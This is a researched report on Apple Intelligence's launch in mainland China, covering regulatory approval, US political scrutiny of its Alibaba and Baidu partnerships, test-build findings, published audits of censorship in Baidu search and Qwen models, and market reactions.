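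This account is plausible and fairly specific for an anonymous one, but it is second-hand evidence about motives, and neither the CAC nor the State Council responded to the newspaper. The official's 2024 forecast does not contradict it, because Apple never quite took the easy route. Apple submitted products it had developed with Alibaba and eventually registered its own model, a step the official had advised against.

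The July notice suggests that trade tension was not the only cause. Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese phone makers appeared on the same list as Apple, the first of its kind. If trade tension were the whole explanation, the CAC would probably have registered the Chinese companies' services much earlier. The standard, which has a section on models that run on devices, had been in force for only eight months. Perhaps the CAC had no settled procedure for phones until then, and every company had to wait for one.

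The wait hurt Apple more than its Chinese competitors. Huawei and other Chinese makers had long been selling phones with AI features in China, while Apple had nothing comparable to offer. It is unclear from the reports how they did this before the July list. They may have used models that already had a general registration, which is close to what the CAC official had recommended to Apple.

### Scrutiny in the United States

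In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the White House and congressional officials were scrutinising Apple's plan to use Alibaba's AI in China. They worried that the deal would help a Chinese company improve its models, spread chatbots subject to Chinese censorship, and leave Apple more exposed to Beijing's demands over data. According to iClarified's summary of a Financial Times report from the following month, the Commerce Department's export control bureau had raised concerns with Apple and Alibaba but had no legal means of blocking the partnership.

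This scrutiny was about Alibaba, and Baidu's smaller part attracted less attention. A year later, on 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added both companies to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, BYD and Baidu to Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). The list names companies that the Pentagon believes help China's armed forces. Both companies rejected the designation in statements to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which published them in *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026). Baidu said there was no credible justification for adding it.

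Alibaba sued the same month. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that on 26 October a federal judge ordered the government not to deny Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists. The order lets Alibaba keep lobbyists who also represent defence contractors, but it leaves the company on the list.

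The Pentagon removed the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec from its military company list in November after a court order, but kept the right to list it again (Zhang, 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*). There was no comparable report for Alibaba or Baidu, and both still appear to be on the list.

The designation does not forbid Apple to work with Alibaba or Baidu. It imposes no formal sanctions, according to Baptista and Chen. It restricts Pentagon contracts with the listed companies and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of their products or services through third parties. The second rule could in principle affect a company like Apple that sells to the government. But only the mainland version of Apple Intelligence uses Qwen and Baidu, so the phones that the Pentagon buys should not include the listed companies' services. Apple announced its partnership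 with Alibaba five days after the October ruling.

The Pentagon's list creates political pressure beyond its legal effect. ANI's *Pentagon Updates China Military Firms List; Alibaba, BYD Added* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned American businesses against dealing with the listed companies and wanted those companies off American stock exchanges. His warning plainly covered what Apple was doing, though he was not speaking about Apple in particular.

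Alibaba has agreed not to train its models on iPhone users' requests. This is stricter than Chinese rules require, since the national standard lets a provider train on what users type if they authorise it and have an easy way to opt out. Baidu has published no such terms for image search. A promise about training also does not determine what the Chinese state can obtain. The standard requires a phone's security module to keep safety logs and to be able to upload or export them, but that passage does not specify who may read them. The people affected would mostly be Chinese users, whose requests would go to a Chinese company on almost any other phone as well.

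The worry about helping Chinese AI companies is harder to dismiss, even if Alibaba never trains on users' requests. Qwen is built into Siri and Writing Tools on millions of expensive phones. Users who sign in with a Qwen account can find their iPhone requests in the Qwen app, which gives them a reason to install it. Baidu gains less because it is only the default for picture searches.

The usual reply is that Apple could not have offered the features in China at all without local partners. The CAC official's advice in 2024 supports this, as does the lack of foreign products among the early approvals. The July registration weakens the reply somewhat, because Apple got its own model through the process and that model handles most of the everyday features, although Alibaba reportedly helped with it. The reply holds up well for the other features, since Apple still needed local replacements for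 ChatGPT and Google. If Washington had stopped Apple, Chinese buyers who wanted these features could have bought a Huawei phone, and Chinese AI companies would have lost few of them as users.

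## What the software shows

The permits suggest that Baidu supplies something other than a generative model. In the test version that developers in mainland China have used since November 2026, Baidu runs the default picture search. Before November, outsiders had only limited evidence: features that Apple switched on by accident in March, a label in test code in June and a privacy text in August.

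### Traces in unfinished software

In the early hours of 31 March, some owners of mainland iPhones found a new "Apple Intelligence and Siri" entry in their settings. City News Service reported that tech bloggers saw it on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models running iOS 26.4. The entry soon disappeared, and people who had already downloaded the models lost access to them. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman suspected the release was an accident. Apple had announced nothing, it was the middle of the night in China, and picture search seemed to use Google, which China blocks.

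It is unclear which version of the software those users had. Apple may have switched on the international version for the wrong people. That would explain why Google appeared, and also Image Playground, an app that makes pictures from descriptions. Users reported having the app in March, but according to Bloomberg's October story, Apple was leaving it out of the mainland release. But City News Service describes the software as labelled for the mainland, and the screenshots in which it answered "ERNIE", though weak evidence, don't fit an international version. Whichever version it was, nobody reported a Baidu picture search, so Apple had either not connected one by then or not switched it on.

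The first sign of a role for Baidu in the software came in June, when the website One Jailbreak compared the first two test versions of iOS 27. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) described the findings in 凤凰网's *苹果iOS 27 Beta 2固件代码曝光，百度视觉搜索组件现身* (2026). The second version had a new component called SearchPartnerInferenceProvider, whose translatable display texts included "Baidu Visual Search". One Jailbreak inferred that Apple was preparing to connect outside search services and might offer different ones in different regions. The only partner name it found was Baidu's.

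The same test version added a switch called "Highlight to Image Search" to the Visual Intelligence settings, off by default, according to iClarified's *What's New in iOS 27 Beta 2* (2026). Apple was evidently working on image search that month, but nothing connects this switch with Baidu.

One Jailbreak also found a new app called SystemVoiceAssistant, which checks availability and region. It took this as a hint that users might one day assign other companies' assistants to the iPhone's side button. The only Baidu label One Jailbreak reported was for visual search, though this app would have been a natural place for Baidu's name if the company had a part in the voice assistant.

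A label in test code is good evidence that Apple was preparing for a service, but it doesn't reliably show whether or when Apple will release it. 凤凰网's *iOS 27代码确认* (2026) concluded from code in August that the mainland features might arrive with the finished iOS 27, but Apple released that version in September without them.

In September, MacRumors' *Apple Considering Ads Inside Visual Intelligence, Code Suggests* (2026) reported code that would let search providers insert their own sponsored results into Visual Intelligence. Aaron Perris, who found the code, compared these results to the sponsored products on Amazon and Google. It is unclear whether Apple would take a share of the revenue, and Apple may never switch the feature on. If Apple does, and extends the feature to mainland China, being the default search provider would be worth more to Baidu than it is now.

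The Baidu label proved accurate, because the November test version had a Baidu service where the label suggested. But in June, the label alone could not have shown whether Apple would keep Baidu as a partner or drop it after a trial.

### The security mechanism

The fifth test version of iOS 27, released in August, contained a privacy text for the mainland version. According to TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026), the phone would process users' requests itself and would not send them to Apple or to the local company behind a required "security mechanism". The phone would download and update this mechanism automatically. Apple would also collect some information anonymously and share it in aggregate. The text did not identify the local company.

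凤凰网 says the phone handles requests on the device "first" (优先), which allows for some requests to go elsewhere, unlike TechNode's summary. The November version fits the Chinese wording better, since Siri sends harder questions to Alibaba's servers. If Apple's text did promise that requests stay on the phone, it can only have meant the requests that Apple's own models handle, not questions to Qwen or picture searches with Baidu.

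The local company is probably Alibaba. Bloomberg had described Alibaba's technology as a filter on the output of Apple's models, and Chinese coverage in October mentioned a safety system that Apple had developed with Alibaba. Such a filter would be consistent with the promise that the local company receives no requests if it ran on the phone. Alibaba might supply a list of forbidden terms, or a small model that classifies text as acceptable or unacceptable. The phone would download it, check each answer and block the unacceptable ones without sending Alibaba any of the text.

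China's national standard for generative AI calls for a similar security module on the phone. The weekly revision of keyword lists would explain the automatic updates, since Apple does not release a new iOS that often. A phone could therefore start refusing a request it had accepted the week before, even though its owner had not installed a new version of iOS.

The standard also calls for safety logs that the phone can upload. Uploading a log to either company would break Apple's promise if the log contained the requests themselves, but not if it only counted blocked answers. None of the published accounts describes what an iPhone's log contains or connects Baidu with the mechanism.

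### The test version of November 2026

MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) reported on 3 November (4 November in Beijing) that developers in China could turn on Apple Intelligence after installing the first iOS 27.3 beta. According to 爱范儿, Apple says it neither stores nor can access the personal data that its on-device models handle.

Users can ask Qwen general questions through Siri, as well as questions about photos, PDF files and presentations. In Writing Tools, an option called 千问创作 (roughly "create with Qwen") produces text and pictures. Testers found Baidu only in the Search option of Visual Intelligence. Users can open Visual Intelligence with the camera button, the Action button on the side of the phone or the Control Centre.

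Many of the other features have little to do with either partner. 凤凰网 lists suggested replies and priority messages in Mail, summaries of recorded calls and voice notes, and a Focus mode that reduces interruptions.

The test version lacks Siri AI and the separate Siri app. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* reports that Image Playground, the newer version of Genmoji and part of the text generation are also missing. Qwen partly replaces Image Playground, since it can make pictures inside Writing Tools. A more capable on-device model may follow. According to 凤凰网's August article, it would run only on phones with 12 GB of memory and still needed further review.

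Apple's region rules also affect picture search. A phone bought in Shanghai should still send picture searches to Baidu by default when its owner is in Paris. An American visitor's phone in Shanghai should still send them to Google, though whether the search works would depend on the visitor's connection.

Apple issued the release candidate early on 8 December, Beijing time, a week after the third test version. A release candidate normally becomes the finished version unless a serious fault turns up. 凤凰网 expected the public release the following week (*苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁*, 2026). The article's feature summary mentions Qwen but not Baidu.

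### One photograph, two companies

A user who photographs a running shoe with a mainland Chinese iPhone can search for the shoe or ask about it. Each option sends the picture to a different company, on different terms.

| | Search | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What leaves the phone | Probably the photograph | The photograph and the question |
| Who receives it | Baidu, unless the user picks another app | Alibaba |
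| What the user does first | Taps Search | Enables Qwen, then asks |
| Terms | Probably Baidu's own privacy policy | No training, targeted advertising or tracking |
| What comes back | Pictures of similar shoes | A written answer |

The entries for Search are partly guesses based on what Apple has published about Google. Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, explains that tapping the search button sends an image from the camera to Google. Google's privacy policies then apply, but Apple hides the user's IP address, which identifies their internet connection. The English text covers Google and ChatGPT but does not mention Baidu or Qwen. Apple may have separate terms for mainland China. If it only replaced Google with Baidu, Baidu receives the whole photograph, including details such as a stranger's face or a street sign.

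If the user picks the shopping app Dewu instead, Dewu presumably receives the picture under its own terms. The tests do not show what such an app gets from the phone.

The terms for Ask are clearer, because Alibaba's promise not to train on users' requests covers the question. Users who sign in with an Apple account can also hide their email addresses from Alibaba.

This difference between the partners is relevant to the earlier dispute over data, in which Baidu reportedly wanted to store and analyse iPhone users' AI queries and Apple refused. If Baidu's ordinary policy applies to picture searches, Baidu may be able to do some of this with the pictures users submit. The pictures would be less useful to Baidu than searches in its own app, where it can connect a search with an account, but they would still show which products and places interest iPhone owners.

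Outside the mainland, Visual Intelligence also looks up some images through Apple. Apple says two techniques keep it from learning what these images show. Private Cloud Compute runs the request on servers designed so that Apple cannot read the data. Private information retrieval lets a phone look up a database entry without revealing which one. It is unclear whether mainland phones use either technique. 凤凰网 wrote in August that some functions relying on computing abroad would not come to China.

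### How image search finds a match

Neither Apple nor Baidu appears to have published what runs behind the Search button. Image search generally works like this:

1. A model turns the user's picture into a vector, a list of numbers. Its developers have trained it to give similar pictures similar vectors.
2. The search company has already done the same for the pictures in its collection and stored the vectors in an index.
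3. The software compares the new vector with those in the index.
4. It ranks the closest pictures and returns them.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness. To calculate it, the software multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

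Take three invented vectors, each with a length of 3:

- the user's photograph of the shoe: (2, 2, 1)
- a shop's picture of a running shoe: (2, 1, 2)
- a picture of a rubber boot: (−1, 2, 2)

For the running shoe, the products are 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. Dividing 8 by 9 (3 × 3) gives about 0.89. For the boot, the products are −2, 4 and 2, which add up to 4, and dividing 4 by 9 gives about 0.44. The running shoe therefore ranks first.

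Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, and a person can rarely say what any single number means. A large index may hold too many pictures to compare one by one, so the software first narrows the search to a likely group and sometimes misses the best match. The search company can then reorder the results for other reasons, such as favouring reliable websites. A score of 0.89 does not prove that the shop's shoe is the same model as the stranger's, so the user has to judge that from the pictures.

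Where the software calculates the vector matters for privacy. 9to5Mac describes how Enhanced Visual Search, a feature of Apple's Photos app, recognises landmarks. The phone picks out the part of the photo that may contain a landmark, turns it into a vector and encrypts it. Only the encrypted vector goes to Apple's server, through another company's relay that hides the phone's IP address. The phone also sends fake queries that the server cannot distinguish from real ones.

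The Baidu button probably does not work this way. A vector from Apple's model would be useless in an index that Baidu built with its own model, because the two models assign different numbers to the same picture. Either the phone has to run Baidu's model or Baidu has to receive the picture. The component that One Jailbreak found has "inference" in its name, which means running a model, but it is unclear from the name whose computer runs it. Apple's description of the Google button makes it more likely that Baidu receives the picture.

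This may also explain some of the confusion over whether Baidu supplies a "model". 爱范儿 writes that Search uses Baidu's "visual model" by default. DoNews' *一文看清楚*, which relays another hands-on test, attributes it to 百度识图, Baidu's image search service. Both can be right, since image search needs a model to produce the vectors, though not a generative model like those listed in the phone permits. If Reuters' source in July was counting this kind of model, the statement that Apple would use models from both Baidu and Alibaba was true but easy to misunderstand.

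AI search in the strict sense would also have to answer questions, such as which shops in Chengdu sell the shoe in size 42 for less than 500 yuan. The service would have to identify the shoe, which image search can help with, then look up current web pages, compare sizes and prices, and write an answer. Baidu could build such a service on top of its image search, but testers saw only matching pictures from Baidu.

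### What the testers found

The most detailed results come from 爱范儿, whose testers tried the first test version within hours of its release.

| Task | Supplier | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple questions and settings | Apple (Siri) | Worked when the request was direct; roundabout wording confused it |
| Find pictures like the camera image | Baidu | Quickly found pictures of the same kind |
| Find similar goods | Dewu | Found similar items for sale |
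| Remove a distant object from a plain background | Apple | Clean result; the file shrank by about 0.2 MB |
| Remove an object from grass or cobblestones | Apple | Left a blurred patch |
| Make a blunt reminder about an overdue proposal sound friendly | Apple | Still stiff |

The result for Baidu is the least informative in the table. The testers did not report how many of the pictures were good matches, and they did not compare Search with Baidu's own app or with Google. They did compare Qwen through Siri with Qwen's own app, and the travel plan it gave through Siri was much less detailed. The test is therefore good evidence that Baidu runs the search, but it provides little information about the quality of the results.

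DoNews reports that when a request to Siri involves shopping, sending a parcel or planning a trip, the user can continue in the Qwen app, which connects to services such as the courier SF Express and Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Someone who asks Siri about buying the running shoes can therefore end up in an Alibaba shop, while someone who searches with Baidu gets pictures. Alibaba looks much better placed than Baidu to earn money from iPhone users.

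These results call for some caution. The test that DoNews relays is by APPSO, one of 爱范儿's own channels, so the two accounts should not count as independent. The test was also very early, and the phone needs a day or two to index its contents before photo search and notification summaries work properly. The iPhone 16 Pro in the test became noticeably hot, and the Photos app sometimes crashed. Apple has released several versions since, so some of these faults may be gone.

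The testers also seem to have identified the suppliers from what the phone displayed. Neither article describes checking where the phone sent its data. A labelled service like Baidu's picture search is hard to miss, but the testers could have overlooked a Baidu service that supplied web results to Siri without showing its name. A developer could look for one by recording which servers the phone contacts while Siri answers. Encryption would hide the content but usually not the server's address, although a relay like the one Apple uses in Photos could hide the address too.

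### The July claim against the software

On the evening of 15 July, 钛媒体's *消息称百度为苹果 Apple 智能提供 AI 搜索功能* (2026) repeated the unnamed sources' claim about images, text and Siri. It then mentioned the "Baidu Visual Search" label, as if this supported the whole claim.

The label supported the part about images, and that part has held up, at least if image search counts as AI search.

So far, the software has not borne out the claim that Baidu's service handles text. When a user asks a question about a picture, Qwen answers. The claim could still be true in a narrower sense if Baidu's service reads the brand name on the shoe and uses it to improve the match. Many image search services can do something like this, and a source might well describe it as handling images and text. But the testers did not report trying it, and most readers in July would have expected a service that answers questions.

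Nobody has reported a Baidu role in Siri, either in the June code or the November tests. When Siri needs outside help, it asks for permission to use Qwen. If a Baidu model also answered questions, the natural design would be a similar request naming Baidu, and 爱范儿's testers would probably have seen it.

The July sources may still have been right about Siri. They described work in progress, and Baidu may have been building something that Apple dropped or is keeping for Siri AI. But outsiders could already have used the test code to guess the part that came true.

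## What audits show about filtering in Chinese search and AI models

When a picture search on a mainland iPhone finds nothing, the user cannot tell whether Baidu had no match or withheld one. An answer from Qwen can also leave something out without any sign. Researchers who sent the same queries to several services and compared the results found political filtering in both Baidu's and Alibaba's products. But there appears to be no published test of the iPhone feature, and the most thorough study of Baidu's search dates from 2023.

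### Baidu and Bing in 2023

*Missing Links* (2023), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, compared eight search services available in China, including Baidu and Microsoft's Bing. To distinguish censored searches from those that simply had no results, Citizen Lab used queries that should always find something. On Baidu, it searched for pages at com.cn addresses that did *not* contain a given phrase. A vast number of pages fit that description, so an empty result meant that the phrase had triggered the filter. The researchers' software then shortened the phrase until only the words responsible were left.

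The researchers ran about 506,000 phrases from other Chinese products' blocklists through this test. They found 60,774 rules, each a word or combination of words that triggers filtering. Some rules emptied the results page, while others limited the results to a whitelist of sites, mostly government pages and state-approved news. The second kind, called "soft" censorship, is harder to notice because the page still looks full.

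In a separate test of 18,863 well-known people's names, Baidu filtered 219 and Bing 189. Baidu blocked only two names outright, including that of Xi Jinping's daughter.

Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader. Baidu had 559 soft rules containing the character for Xi, many of them for puns on the president's name. Bing had one, which caught every query containing that character, including the name of the actress Xi Xue. To estimate each rule's reach, the researchers counted the web pages that matched it. By this measure, Bing filtered more political and religious material, while Baidu filtered more material about sex, illegal goods and other crime. Baidu also let more sites through for soft-censored queries. Its two main lists approved 70 and 301 of the 326 sites tested, compared with 92 for Bing.

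The study covers only rules triggered by the words in a query. It would not detect pages that Baidu had removed from its index. A photograph has no query words, so these rules would affect searches by photograph only if Baidu's software first converted the image to text.

### Newer evidence on Baidu

There appears to be no published audit of Baidu's image search, although such audits are feasible. *From Verification to Amplification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited reverse image search as a tool for checking misleading pictures.

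There is little recent research on Baidu's text search. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (2024) found that Baidu altered many search suggestions, but could not distinguish moderation from the effect of users' own searches. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) summarises an older comparison in which 171 of Baidu's results led to pages blocked in China, against 400 of Google's, out of 3,160 tested. Having fewer dead links makes the filtering less noticeable. Baidu also often hid links to Hudong Baike, a rival online encyclopedia. This kind of commercial favouritism could matter more than political filtering to someone shopping by camera.

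WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, provides the best clue to how a picture filter might work. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) found that WeChat blocked images because of text in them or because they resembled blacklisted pictures. WeChat also kept digital fingerprints of forbidden files, but these match only identical files, so they can't catch a new photograph. If Baidu used similar methods, it would allow a photo of a shoe but might block one of a protest banner.

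*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Baidu sells AI censorship tools to smaller companies. Baidu probably filters its own image search too, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### How often language models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine language models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32% of the time. The other Chinese models ranged from 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan), with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

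Error rates differed less between the Chinese and American models. About 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models' responses. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

The study did not cover Qwen, and it tested a 2023 version of Ernie Bot. Pan and Xu also chose most of the questions because they concerned subjects that China censors, so the 32% rate is far above what an ordinary user would encounter.

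Chinese AI models rarely refuse questions on everyday subjects. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) counted 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts at financial questions by models from eight Chinese companies. ERNIE 5.1 and Qwen3-Max refused none. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a liquor company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. On topics from Wikipedia, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found refusal rates of 2.5% to 2.7% for DeepSeek, between GPT-5's 1.2% and GPT-4.1's 3.9%. The topics DeepSeek refused included political persecution in China.

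### Deliberate filtering or skewed training data

A model may avoid a subject because its developer restricted it. It may also know little about the subject because decades of censorship have removed it from the Chinese text used for training.

Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations by asking the same questions in English, which should have removed most of the difference if Chinese training text were the whole cause. The models refused less often in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This comparison excluded Ernie Bot, which they questioned only in Chinese. They also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. A generally weaker or more cautious model should refuse those too, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions.

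These tests suggest that training data isn't the only cause, but Pan and Xu don't rule out that it contributes. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt found signs of censorship in every model they evaluated. Fortune (2026) describes research into how Chinese propaganda enters training data and notes that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

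The most direct evidence of deliberate filtering comes from tests of live services. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five services in March 2025, including Baidu-Chat and Qwen, with web search switched on. They sent 80 sensitive queries in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and read the traffic between the browser and the server. They found that services blocked users' queries, web searches and finished answers. Sometimes the server sent a nearly complete answer that the browser did not show. Missing training data cannot explain these cases, because the model had already written an answer.

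Baidu-Chat is also the system in these studies most like the AI search described in the July reports, because it combines a language model with web results.

### Pictures and slanted answers

Tests that use images are the most relevant to the Ask button in Visual Intelligence. Ryan and colleagues showed 200 politically sensitive images to Chinese models, including Ernie Bot and Qwen, and found censorship at several layers of the systems.

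*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine downloadable models in 21,708 trials, again with a core set of 200 images. Besides refusals, it counted answers that advanced the government's account, such as calling a column of tanks in Beijing a military parade. Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while such answers rose from 4.8% to 33.0%.

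Steering users with slanted answers is worse for them than refusing, because a refusal at least tells them to look elsewhere. The trend from refusing to steering is uncertain because it covers only four generations of models, which differed in size and design. The AI judges that graded the answers missed more than half of the slanted ones that human experts identified in a sample, so the true rates may be higher. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found a similar shift in Qwen's text models.

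Slanted answers were more common when the researchers named a subject in text (36.5%) than when they showed a picture of it (9.8%), possibly because the models often failed to recognise what was in the picture. An iPhone user who photographs a monument and types its name may therefore be more likely to get a slanted answer than one who sends only the photo and asks what it shows.

Qwen also writes new text on the iPhone. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models to help with lawful political activity, changing only where it was set. Four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max, together refused 86% of the English requests set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. When the requests were in Chinese, the gap was about 20 percentage points, but the models deflected more often than in English, for example by pointing to official channels.

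| Audit | Baidu product | Alibaba product | Material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizen Lab, 2023 | Web search and Baidu Zhidao, a question-and-answer site | None | Text searches |
| Pan and Xu | Ernie Bot, 2023 | None | Political questions |
| Ablove and colleagues | Baidu-Chat | Qwen-2.5-Max | Live chat with web search |
| Ryan and colleagues | Ernie Bot | Qwen | Sensitive images |
| Yang and colleagues | None | Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 | Images and named subjects |
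| Liu and colleagues | None | Qwen3.8 Max, Qwen2.5-7B | Requests for political help |

### How far the findings apply to the iPhone

Filtering depends on the route to a model as well as the model itself. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* tested ERNIE and Qwen through intermediaries, and warns that the companies' own services might still have filtered the same questions. The iPhone is another route, where Alibaba may apply the filter from its own app, a stricter one, or a different one agreed with Apple. The Qwen models that Yang and colleagues tested were small enough to run on a home computer, and those serving iPhones are probably larger.

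Qwen's answers on the iPhone therefore probably avoid or slant some political subjects, but the percentages above are poor estimates of how often they do.

The findings matter least for picture matching, since a lamp or a pair of shoes is rarely sensitive. Questions about places, people and events are more likely to be filtered, sometimes unexpectedly. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao. Qwen might well answer that question, but the example is relevant because tourists point their phones at such places.

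### Apple's choice

The case against Apple is that it has built state filtering into the operating system. Chinese users have long had filtered search engines, but Writing Tools also handles private letters and notes. Liu and colleagues point out that limits on what a model will help with affect drafting and translating, which the moderation of public posts did not affect. No tester has reported the security mechanism blocking a rewrite of a private email, but if it did, it would be filtering text the user had not yet sent to anyone.

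The filtering may also continue when people travel abroad, as the mainland features do. Reporters Without Borders set its test accounts for Ernie, Qwen and DeepSeek to New York, and its report *Controlling information in the age of AI* still describes censorship as built into these chatbots. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) found that Microsoft's Bing applied Chinese political censorship to search suggestions in North America.

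The defence is that Apple is obeying local law, as every phone maker in China must. It could not have registered a model that answers everything, because the registration tests include questions the model must refuse. Without these features, many of Apple's customers would use Baidu's and Alibaba's own apps, which also filter. Users can also choose another app for picture search or decline to send a question to Qwen.

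Compliance with Chinese law is a good answer to the charge that Apple filters at all, but a weaker defence of how much it filters. Chinese companies generally compile their own blocklists, and Citizen Lab found large differences between services under the same law. Microsoft said in 2014 that Bing removed results as narrowly as possible to comply, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New research claims that Microsoft’s Bing censors heavily within China*. In 2023, Bing's political rules were broader than Baidu's. Microsoft told Fox News that it had not yet been able to analyse those findings fully.

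A foreign company may filter too much out of caution, or because one crude rule is cheaper to maintain than hundreds of precise ones. Apple's legal defence covers only the filtering that the law requires. Without a test of the iPhone itself, outsiders cannot tell whether Apple and its partners go further.

### An audit of the mainland version

An auditor would need two iPhones of the same model, one bought in mainland China and one abroad, as well as access to Baidu's image search and the Qwen app. The auditor should submit the same pictures and questions to all four several times within the same week, in Chinese and English. The pictures should include shopping items and matched pairs, such as a crowd at a concert and a crowd at a protest.

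| Comparison | What a difference could mean |
| --- | --- |
| Search on the mainland iPhone and Baidu's own image search | A filter or setting specific to the iPhone |
| Baidu's image search and Google's | Filtering by Baidu, or a different collection of pictures |
| Ask on the mainland iPhone and the Qwen app | A different filter or model for Apple's users |
| Writing Tools on the two iPhones | Apple's mainland model or the security mechanism |

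The comparison with Google is the hardest to interpret, because Baidu may not have a picture rather than be filtering it. Citizen Lab's method of asking for something that must exist would help. The auditor could choose a shoe whose photo reliably brings up other shoes, then photograph it beside a card with a sensitive phrase and again beside a card with a harmless phrase, as a control. If the shoes disappeared from the results only with the sensitive card, a filter would be the likely cause. The auditor should also record which websites the results come from, in case Baidu limits the sources instead of returning no results.

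Reviewers who do not know which phone produced Qwen's answers should check them for omissions and slant as well as refusals. Testing shopping results requires a large sample of pictures, because any filtering there is probably rare. If all 300 pictures in a random sample returned normal results, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below roughly 1% (3 divided by 300).

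An auditor could do much of this work outside China but would still have to repeat some tests inside the country, in case Baidu's or Alibaba's servers treat foreign connections differently.

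## What share prices, phone sales and company accounts show

On 15 July 2026, when the CAC published Apple's registration and both Chinese partners confirmed their work with Apple, Alibaba's American shares rose by as much as 7.9% and Baidu's by as much as 4%. Alibaba closed up 4.7%, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Overnight US stocks*. Baidu closed at $111.48, up 1.6%, according to Trendlyne's *Baidu Inc (ADR) Live Stock Price Today, Share Analysis and Chart*. Apple rose 4% and, as Webull reports, reached a new high of $328.73.

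### Share prices on 15 July

The S&P 500 gained 0.38% that day, and the Nasdaq Golden Dragon index, which tracks Chinese companies listed in the United States, gained 2.9%.

| Company | Change at the close | Estimated change in value | Compared with the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | +4.7% | +$13 billion | 1.8 points above Golden Dragon |
| Baidu | +1.6% | +$0.6 billion | 1.3 points below Golden Dragon |
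| Apple | +4% | +$180 billion | 3.6 points above the S&P 500 |

The changes in value are approximate because they use share counts from later in the year. Google Finance valued Alibaba at $272.55 billion in September, at a price of $109.65, which implies about 2.49 billion American shares. Its September figures for Baidu imply about 342 million. Alibaba's July price of about $120 is an estimate based on its Hong Kong shares the next day, eight of which equal one American share. Apple's net income divided by its earnings per share, both from Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026), gives about 14.6 billion shares.

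Baidu's shares did worse than the index on the day the company confirmed a partnership with Apple. Investors may already have expected the deal, since the press had described Baidu's part in Visual Intelligence a year earlier. Some may have hoped for a larger role and sold when they learned that Alibaba had it.

One day's prices cannot settle this because too much happened at once. The approval, the two confirmations and the first reports about AI search all came out before or around the start of American trading. The United States also published lower inflation figures than investors had expected, which tends to lift shares. Alibaba's shares can also move this much without any news from Apple. Morningstar's *Alibaba Up Over 10%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026) describes a bigger jump on 8 July. Apple completed its registration that day, but the CAC did not publish it for another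 week, so the two are probably unrelated unless the news leaked.

Hong Kong trading is no more helpful. Webull reports that on 16 July Baidu's shares there were up 3.9% and Alibaba's 4.8%. But much of this rise reflected gains already made in New York, so adding the two days' gains together would count some of them twice. Baidu was trading about 2% above its New York close. TechNode's report, published that morning, may have contributed, but so may a general rise in the market.

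The gain did not last. By 18 September Baidu's American shares had fallen to $89.93, 19% below their close on 15 July.

### What Baidu may gain

Baidu's search business needs help. The company's results for the third quarter of 2026, as reported in 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) and 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026), show advertising shrinking while the cloud business grows:

| Revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
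| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 30.8 billion yuan | −1% |
| Online marketing (advertising) | 11.9 billion yuan | −22% |
| AI businesses | 13.2 billion yuan | +37% |
| – Cloud infrastructure | 8.2 billion yuan | +94% |
| – AI applications | 2.6 billion yuan | About the same |
| – AI-native marketing | 2.4 billion yuan | −15% |

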